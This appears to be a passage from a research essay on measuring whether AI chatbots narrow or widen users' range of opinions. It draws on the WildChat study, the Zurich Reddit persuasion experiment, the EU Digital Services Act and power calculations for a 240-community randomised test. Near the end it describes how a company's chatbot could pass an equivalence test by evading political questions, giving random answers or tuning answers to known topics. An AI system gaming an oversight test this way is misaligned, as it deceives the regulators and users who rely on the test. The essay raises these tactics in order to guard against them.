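Qiu and colleagues studied real conversations using WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year, through a site that gave access to the models. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated, then extracted concepts from the rest and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader categories above them. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

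They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts lie in the tree:

$$D = 1-\frac{\log E\big[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}$$

|T| is the number of concepts in the whole tree, |T_uv| is the number in the smallest branch that contains both concepts u and v, and E is the average over random pairs. If a tree has a million concepts and every pair shares a branch of 1,000, D is 0.5. It is 1 if the concepts have nothing in common below the top of the tree, and 0 if they are all identical.

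The simplest prediction, that diversity falls over time, received mixed support. In the main analysis, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Both changes were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues then tested whether the trend bent downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend at the switch suggests the new version caused it. In the main analysis, the trend bent downwards at all three switches for which they had data. Some other measures gave weaker results, and one showed a slight upward bend at the last switch.

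They also followed between 181 and 272 heavy users, depending on the measure, while controlling for time, language and other differences. All six measures suggested that version changes reduced diversity, but only two of the effects were statistically significant. The effect on the main measure was not significant (p = 0.07).

Even if new versions caused the decline, they may not have done so by repeating users' beliefs. A new version may also write differently, refuse different requests or be better at certain tasks. If it refused more requests to discuss religion, for example, users might mention fewer religious concepts even though their faith hadn't changed.

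The records also show which topics people raised, but not their positions on them. If a court ruling led everyone to ask about abortion, the diversity of concepts would fall even if opinions on abortion remained as divided as before. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence, and the results are better evidence of a change in what people asked ChatGPT about than in what they believed.

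### AI comments on public forums

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested persuasion more directly by secretly posting AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview. Ho (2025) reports that the forum had 3.8 million users and that moderators learned of the experiment only after it had run for several months. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical".

Members of the forum post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and mark replies that change their mind. Researchers can use these marks to help count successful arguments, but the marks do not show where on an opinion scale a person started or finished. Members have also asked to hear opposing views, so their reactions may not predict how people respond to unwanted comments elsewhere.

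*Stirring Ripples Across the Lake* (Duan, Zhang and Xue, 2026) examines how comments from an AI account that takes part as a member affect the range of opinions users express. Any study of this kind is limited to the opinions of people who choose to comment. Suppose equal numbers of readers hold opinions of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If they all comment, the standard deviation of the expressed opinions is 0.354. If a moderate AI comment provokes only the people at 0 and 1 to reply, the standard deviation rises to 0.5, although nobody has changed their mind.

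The posts may also differ. An AI account that picks livelier discussions will appear among more varied comments even if it has no effect on them. Assigning posts at random would remove this bias but would not control who replies.

### Selection and changing models

Surveys could measure opinions directly, but comparing chatbot users with non-users is unreliable. The Reuters Institute found that people at the far left and far right are more likely than average to use chatbots for news. Suppose opinions are again split evenly among the five positions, and 16% of people at each end use a chatbot, compared with 8% of everyone else. The standard deviation of opinions is then 0.401 among users and 0.347 among non-users, even if the chatbot has no effect.

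Surveying the same people before and after they start using a chatbot removes this initial difference. But people with strong views may follow politics more closely and react more to a campaign or scandal, so the groups could still have diverged without AI.

Changes to deployed systems also make their effects harder to measure. The newest model Wright and colleagues tested was GPT-5, and the WildChat records cover versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are older still. A company can also change its chatbot's instructions without releasing a new model, and Anthropic found that such instructions can appreciably affect even-handedness. A year-long survey may therefore average the effects of several systems. When everyone receives an update on the same day, there is no comparison group.

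Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run randomised studies on their own users. Researchers outside the companies could ask volunteers to install a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. If the researchers also surveyed participants' opinions, either design could provide a no-AI baseline, or at least a comparison between two versions of the chatbot.

### The European duty on civic discourse

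The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires some companies to assess at least once a year whether their services pose systemic risks, including "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". They must take reasonable measures against the risks they find and pay for an independent audit of their compliance.

The duty applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them as "very large". It covers AI features that are part of a designated service, such as Grok on X or AI summaries in Google Search. It applies to a separate chatbot only if the Commission designates that chatbot too.

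The Act does not define civic discourse or specify how to measure harm to it. In March 2024 the Commission asked eight large services how they were managing the risks of generative AI, including false answers, deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. In its election guidelines that year, it recommended steps such as labelling AI-generated material. The Commission did not ask companies in either document to measure how widely their users' opinions vary, and no regulator appears to have asked them to since.

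A company could therefore meet the duty by reporting on false content and political bias without finding out whether its users' views had moved closer together or further apart. The Act also lets approved researchers request platform data to study systemic risks. That data can show what people saw and posted, but researchers would still need to survey users to learn what they thought.

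## Turning the models into measurable targets

The Digital Services Act sets no such target, but a company or regulator could use any of four quantities from the models and experiments: the share of users whose confidence threshold includes the AI system's position, the influence curve of its messages, the number of clusters of opinion a model projects in the long run, and the change in the spread of views relative to a randomised control group. At present only the change in spread is sound enough to be the main target, though the influence curve is a useful supplement.

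### The share of users within reach

Suppose an AI system takes position s on a question, and person i has the opinion x_i and the threshold ε_i. The share of users within reach is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\,|s-x_i|\le\varepsilon_i\,\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the system's position lies within the user's threshold and 0 otherwise. To calculate R, researchers need each user's opinion, the system's position on the same scale and each user's threshold for that system. They also have to assume that users have a sharp cut-off, although the experiments found little evidence of one. Finally, they have to assume that the system takes the same position with everyone, which an agreeable chatbot does not.

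Even if people do have cut-offs, estimating them takes unusually complete data. In *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025) generated artificial data from a slightly softened Deffuant model and tried to recover its settings. They recovered the threshold almost exactly when they knew the step size, but they also knew everyone's starting opinion and had a record of every meeting, including those that changed nobody's mind. A chat log records the answer someone received but not whether it changed their opinion. R also requires a separate threshold for each person, and few people ask a chatbot about one issue often enough to reveal theirs.

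Small errors in the threshold have large effects on R. If opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the system is at 0.5, it reaches 40% of people when the threshold is 0.2 and 60% when it is 0.3.

Even a perfectly accurate R would not show whether the system narrows or widens opinion. In the running example, a filtered chatbot at 0.5 reaches the same two people whether the threshold is 0.20 or 0.25, but it widens opinion at 0.20 and unites the group at 0.25.

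### The influence curve of AI messages

Researchers can estimate an influence curve without assuming a cut-off. For a message at distance d from a person's opinion, it is

$$f(d) = E[\Delta \mid \text{message at distance } d] - E[\Delta \mid \text{no message}]$$

Here Δ is the person's change of opinion, positive if towards the message. The second term comes from a control group that has the same starting opinions but sees no message.

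Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of two points, the experiment needs about 880 people who see a message and 880 who do not. Covering five separate distance bands takes roughly 8,800 people in total.

Estimating the strength of influence from records of conversations is less reliable. In simulations by Borile and colleagues, the estimated step size was 10% to 15% too high, because only meetings that changed opinions carried information about it. An experiment that measures opinions before and after a message avoids this bias.

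The curve accounts only for distance, but the experiments suggest that trust, the chatbot's apparent party and the quality of its arguments matter too. It also describes only one exposure to one version of a system. Above all, the effect on spread depends on who receives which messages, so an agreeable chatbot and one that argues for the middle position with everybody could have identical curves but opposite effects. The curve can help explain a change in spread but is a poor substitute for measuring it.

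### The projected number of clusters

A regulator worried about lasting division might prefer a forecast. The target would then be

$$\Delta_K = K(x(0),\hat\varepsilon,\text{AI}) - K(x(0),\hat\varepsilon,\text{no AI})$$

K is the number of clusters left when opinions in the chosen model stop changing, x(0) is the set of starting opinions and ε̂ is the set of estimated thresholds. The forecast also needs an update rule, a network of who talks to whom and a minimum size for a group to count as a cluster. It assumes that all of these stay the same throughout the process.

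The Deffuant model produces approximately 1/(2ε) large clusters, rounded down, where ε is the threshold. A threshold of 0.24 therefore gives two clusters and 0.26 gives one. No survey can distinguish those thresholds, and cluster counts are unstable even when the threshold is known. Better statistical methods help somewhat. *Likelihood-Based Methods Improve Parameter Estimation in Opinion Dynamics Models* (2023) reports that calculating the likelihood of each interaction estimates the threshold much more accurately than adjusting a simulation until its summary figures match the data. But when Borile and colleagues estimated the threshold and the step size together, some combinations of true values produced several competing solutions.

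Errors in measuring opinions can also distort a model's forecasts. In *The sensitivity of the Deffuant model to measurement error*, Carpentras and Quayle (2021) compared forecasts from accurate opinions with forecasts from mismeasured ones, using an error index that runs from 0% to 100%. In short runs with 200 simulated people, chance differences in who met whom produced an error of about 5%. Rounding opinions to a scale with four or more points added almost nothing, but yes-or-no answers raised the error to 34%.

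For realistic data, uneven scales were a bigger problem than random noise. Carpentras and Quayle built two scales of trust in science from the same survey and found that the steps on one did not correspond evenly to the steps on the other. This unevenness alone implied an error of 18%. They put the error from random noise at 8.5%, although their formula gives 12% for the noise they report. They recommend short forecasts that researchers keep updating with new data, as meteorologists do. A projection of the final clusters is instead a single long-range forecast, and nobody could check it in time to hold a company to it.

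### The change in spread

The remaining target compares two groups that researchers have formed at random, one with the AI system and one without:

$$L = \ln\frac{s_{\text{AI}}}{s_{\text{control}}}$$

Here s is the standard deviation of opinions in each group at the end of the study. L is zero if the two standard deviations are equal and negative if opinions are closer together with the system. When L is small, it is close to the fractional difference between them, so −0.05 means the standard deviation is about 5% lower with the system. Medical researchers use the same measure. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* applies it to antidepressant trials to test whether some patients respond more than others.

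*One dataset, four meta-analyses* also describes a version that divides each standard deviation by the group's average. That version would be a mistake here, because reversing an opinion scale turns an average of 30 into 70 without changing how far apart people are.

The data are the final opinions of both groups. The comparison assumes that assignment was random, that the two groups did not influence each other, that the survey measured opinions equally well in both, and that the system did not affect who dropped out.

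None of this requires a bounded-confidence model. If the standard deviation is 25 in one group and 23.75 in the other, the system has reduced it by an estimated 5%, whether people have thresholds, stay attached to their first opinions or follow some unknown rule. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) shows, also without a model of influence, that if the spread is smaller in the treated group, the effects must be negatively correlated with the opinions people would otherwise have held, lowering high opinions relative to low ones. Equal spreads, however, do not prove that everyone responded alike, as *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (2014) points out.

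A bounded-confidence model is still useful for deciding when to measure, because a filtered chatbot's effect can switch between narrowing and widening the spread of views over time. The model can also suggest why the spread changed and whether the change might last after the chatbot is removed. If the model's assumptions are wrong, its explanation is less reliable, but the measured difference is still valid.

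### A test with 240 communities

Randomising individuals would be easier, but people who use the system talk to people who do not, so its effects can reach the control group. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports two parallel experiments on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, that tested changes meant to encourage sharing. Randomising individual users gave an estimated increase in shares of 7.8%. Randomising clusters of connected users gave 26.6%, because far less of the effect reached the control group. Sharing spreads unusually easily between people, so the gap could be smaller for opinions.

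The test proposed here would recruit 240 communities with few ties to each other, such as workplaces, clubs or student residences, each with about 50 people. After a first survey, the researchers would pair communities whose views have similar averages and spreads, then toss a coin to decide which community in each pair uses the AI system. The other would use a search engine without AI summaries. For six months, every participant would spend ten minutes a week looking into one of the study's topics. The no-AI baseline is therefore what people would think after searching, rather than after no research at all.

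The weekly task matters because ordinary use may be too rare to have a detectable effect. If only a tenth of a population discusses an issue with a chatbot, and these people move a fifth of the way to the average opinion, the standard deviation for the whole population falls by just 1.8%. The proposed test therefore measures the effect of regular use, and estimating the effect of current habits would take a much larger study.

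The researchers would survey everyone again after one, three and six months, and once more three months after the weekly task ends. Before the study starts, they would name the six-month result as the main one. The last survey would show whether any effect persists, since the Friedkin-Johnsen and bounded-confidence models can differ on this.

Existing experiments contain many of these parts. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* collected background measures in a separate first wave, and *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) gave its control group a writing task without AI, with questionnaires before and after. But these experiments did not study whole communities or use a measure of spread as the main outcome.

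The researchers would calculate L from everyone in each arm, then repeatedly swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs of communities and recalculate it. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are as far from zero as the real one, the difference is statistically significant. This method doesn't require normally distributed opinions. Standard tests of unequal variances, such as Levene's, treat people as independent and would overstate the certainty of the result.

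They should also report the spread of views within and between communities, because communities, like the mediated groups, can each reach internal agreement while the population stays divided.

### How many people it needs

If opinions are roughly normal and people are independent, the sampling variance of L is about 1/(2(N − 1)) for each arm, or 1/(N − 1) in total, where N is the number of people per arm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% fall at the 5% significance level, the researchers need

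$$N \approx 1+\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln 0.95)^2} \approx 1+\frac{7.85}{0.00263} \approx 3{,}000$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

People in one community resemble each other, so each additional member provides less new information. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

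$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1+(50-1)\times 0.02 = 1.98$$

Here m is the number of people per community and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike members of the same community are. The required sample size roughly doubles, to about 6,000 people per arm.

| Fall in standard deviation | Independent people per arm | People per arm in communities of 50 | Communities per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
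| 10% | 710 | 1,400 | 29 |
| 5% | 2,980 | 5,910 | 119 |
| 2% | 19,230 | 38,080 | 762 |

A 5% change is a reasonable size to look for. Hewitt and colleagues measured a rise of 0.11 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after policy conversations with chatbots, which would be about 4% if opinions began with a standard deviation of 2.5.

Recruiting larger communities helps less than recruiting more of them. With 500 people in each community, the design effect is 10.98 and the test needs about 33,000 people per arm in 66 communities. That is more than five times as many people for a little over half as many communities. The plan also has to allow for dropout. If a fifth of members miss the final survey, each arm needs 133 communities.

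These figures are approximate because the intraclass correlation that matters for a standard deviation is that of squared distances from the average, not of opinions themselves. If opinions are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.02, their squared distances have a correlation of only 0.0004, and clustering barely reduces precision. But some communities are more divided than others, which raises the correlation of squared distances, so 0.02 is a cautious guess that a pilot study should replace.

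If opinions are not normally distributed, the number of independent people required is about (κ − 1)/2 times the number for a normal distribution, where κ is the kurtosis. Evenly spread opinions have a kurtosis of 1.8 and require about 1,200 people per arm, while a distribution with a kurtosis of 6 requires about 7,500.

Simulation can handle these complications together. *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials* (Ekstrand, Kluver and Higley, 2026) uses it to plan experiments on newsletters. For the opinion test, researchers could simulate 240 communities with a bounded-confidence model, apply the planned analysis, and repeat this a thousand times to see how often the analysis detects the effect. An error in the model could make the study too small but could not bias its result.

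Adjusting for the initial spread of views, measured in the first survey, can reduce the number of people needed. If people's answers six months apart correlate at 0.8 and are roughly normally distributed, the adjustment removes about 41% of the sampling variance, so each arm needs 3,500 people instead of 5,900. Min and colleagues achieved reductions of 88% to 94%, but they were measuring user retention, which past behaviour predicts much better.

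### Showing that an effect is small

A company will usually want to show that its system does not change the spread of views much, but a result that isn't statistically significant cannot show this. Suppose a study with 200 independent people per arm finds a standard deviation 5% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 17% fall to a 9% rise, so the result is not significant, but a large effect is still quite possible. A company that only had to avoid a significant result could pass by running a small study.

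An equivalence test puts the burden the other way round. The researchers set a tolerance Δ in advance and run two one-sided tests, the procedure that *Equivalence Tests* describes for averages. Applied to L, both of these conditions must hold:

$$\frac{L+\Delta}{SE} > 1.645 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{L-\Delta}{SE} < -1.645$$

SE is the standard error of L. The conditions rule out a fall or a rise larger than the tolerance, each at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie within the tolerance. In the study with 200 people per arm, the interval would be far too wide.

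With Δ = 0.051, the system passes if the data rule out a fall in the standard deviation of more than 5% and a rise of more than about 5.3%. If the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires about 3,260 independent people per arm, or 6,450 in communities of 50. If the system lowers the standard deviation by 2%, which is within the tolerance, the number needed in communities of 50 almost doubles, to about 12,700. Companies whose systems have smaller effects can therefore pass with smaller studies.

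The tolerance depends on whether a wider range of views is better for the question at hand, so it can't be calculated from statistics, but comparisons can inform the choice. For example, the deliberative polls on the same proposals the chatbots discussed reduced the standard deviation by 0.13 points, or about 5% if it started at 2.5, and few people would call those polls harmful. Someone other than the company should set the tolerance before seeing the data.

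### Measurement error and repeated surveys

People's answers to the same question vary from one time to the next, and this noise hides part of any change in spread. Suppose the true standard deviation falls by 5%, from 25 to 23.75, and every answer includes random error with a standard deviation of 10. The measured standard deviation then falls by only 4.3%, from 26.9 to 25.8. Detecting this smaller drop takes about 4,070 independent people per arm, compared with the 2,980 that would be enough without the error.

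In an equivalence test, the same noise favours the company because it makes every system look closer to harmless. Asking two equivalent questions on each topic solves much of the problem. If the errors in the two answers are independent, the covariance between the answers estimates the variance of opinion without the noise. The researchers should make this correction separately in each arm, since regular discussion with a chatbot might make people answer more consistently without bringing their views closer together.

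Uneven scales are harder to correct. If each step near the top of a scale covers a wider range of opinion than a step in the middle, a uniform upward shift in views will look like narrowing. Results that hold on two differently worded scales are more trustworthy.

Surveys can also affect the people who take them. Someone who has answered a question about the death penalty four times may remember the previous answer or start reading about the subject. Both arms receive the same surveys, so this does not bias the comparison by itself, but it might change how people respond to the AI system. The researchers could leave a random tenth of each community out of the intermediate surveys and check whether that group's final answers differ from everyone else's.

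### Several topics and several AI systems

A system might narrow opinion on nuclear power and widen it on immigration. Averaging L over topics would hide both effects, so the researchers should report every topic. If they test ten unrelated topics at the 5% level and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 40%. Testing each topic at the 0.5% level reduces that chance to about 5%, but increases the number of independent people needed per arm from about 2,980 to 5,060.

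Equivalence tests have the opposite difficulty. If a system must stay within the tolerance on all ten topics and has an 80% chance of passing on each, its chance of passing on all ten could be as low as 11%. A regulator could require a larger study, or accept an equivalence test on the average across topics and investigate any topic with a clear breach.

Participants may also use other chatbots. If people in the control communities use them, the difference between the arms will shrink and the system will seem less harmful than it is. The researchers should ask about this use in every survey but keep everyone in their assigned arm, because removing those who used another chatbot would undo the randomisation.

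Systems that each stay within the tolerance may still have a large effect together, for instance if they argue for opposite positions. To study this, researchers could assign 60 communities to each of four groups: neither system, only the first, only the second, or both. All 240 communities then contribute to the estimate of each system's average effect. Detecting whether the systems change each other's effects takes about four times as many communities as detecting an average effect of the same size.

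### Random and evasive answers

A chatbot that refused to discuss politics would easily pass an equivalence test, and one that gave arbitrary answers might pass too. Suppose opinions have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 12, and everyone moves a fifth of the way towards the chatbot's position. If the chatbot argues for 14 with a random half of its users and for 86 with the rest, opinions within each half become more alike, but the two halves move apart just enough to keep the overall standard deviation at 12. The typical user still moves by about seven points, in a direction chosen by chance.

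The first and last surveys would expose this, because individual opinions would have changed more in the AI arm than in the control arm. The researchers should therefore report the average size of individual changes alongside L. They could also ask the system the same question many times from separate accounts to check whether its position varies for no good reason.

Measuring people's opinions doesn't detect evasion, so evasion requires a different check. A target for the spread of opinions also needs minimum standards for how many reasonable questions the system answers, how accurate the answers are, and whether users find them helpful. Otherwise the easiest way to meet the target is to make the product worse, and users who get no answer may turn to an untested system.

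A company that knew the topics in advance could adjust its answers on those alone, so the researchers should draw the topics at random from a long public list after the company has fixed the version to be tested. They should also compare the answers participants receive with those from ordinary accounts the researchers have opened without telling the company.

### Who could run the test

A company could run the test most easily, because it can assign users different versions of its system and record what they see. It would still have to survey users about their opinions, and it has an interest in the result. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, report that some platforms favour "independence by permission", in which researchers propose hypotheses and the platform tests them. They warn against this arrangement, citing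 a joint study between Meta and outside academics. Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms around the 2020 American election, and because the study did not disclose this, Meta's platforms appeared better at curbing misinformation than they normally were.

University researchers could run the proposed test without a company's help by paying for participants' accounts and conducting the surveys themselves. They would need participants' consent to record conversations, and they could not stop the company from updating its system during the test. If the company cooperated, they would ask it to keep the system fixed or provide a dated log of changes, to assign participants by community, and to share records of what each consenting participant saw. The company should not see the survey answers before the analysis is complete.

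The legal route to some of this data has recently widened in the European Union. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and gave it until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is not yet clear how much of the product these duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. They argue that the chat function could count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must also assess.

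Researchers can apply for data that is not public if they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, *FAQs*, 2025). A national authority normally decides within 80 working days whether to send the company a request. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data they may request, including records of the content individuals saw and the results of companies' own randomised tests.

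These rules give access to data that a company already holds, but do not oblige it to run new experiments. A company can also ask the authority to amend a request for data that does not exist. If OpenAI has never surveyed users' opinions in a randomised test, researchers cannot calculate the change in the spread of opinions from its records. They could instead combine the company's exposure records with their own surveys of consenting users, or a regulator could encourage the company to assign a new version by community and let an independent team measure people's opinions.
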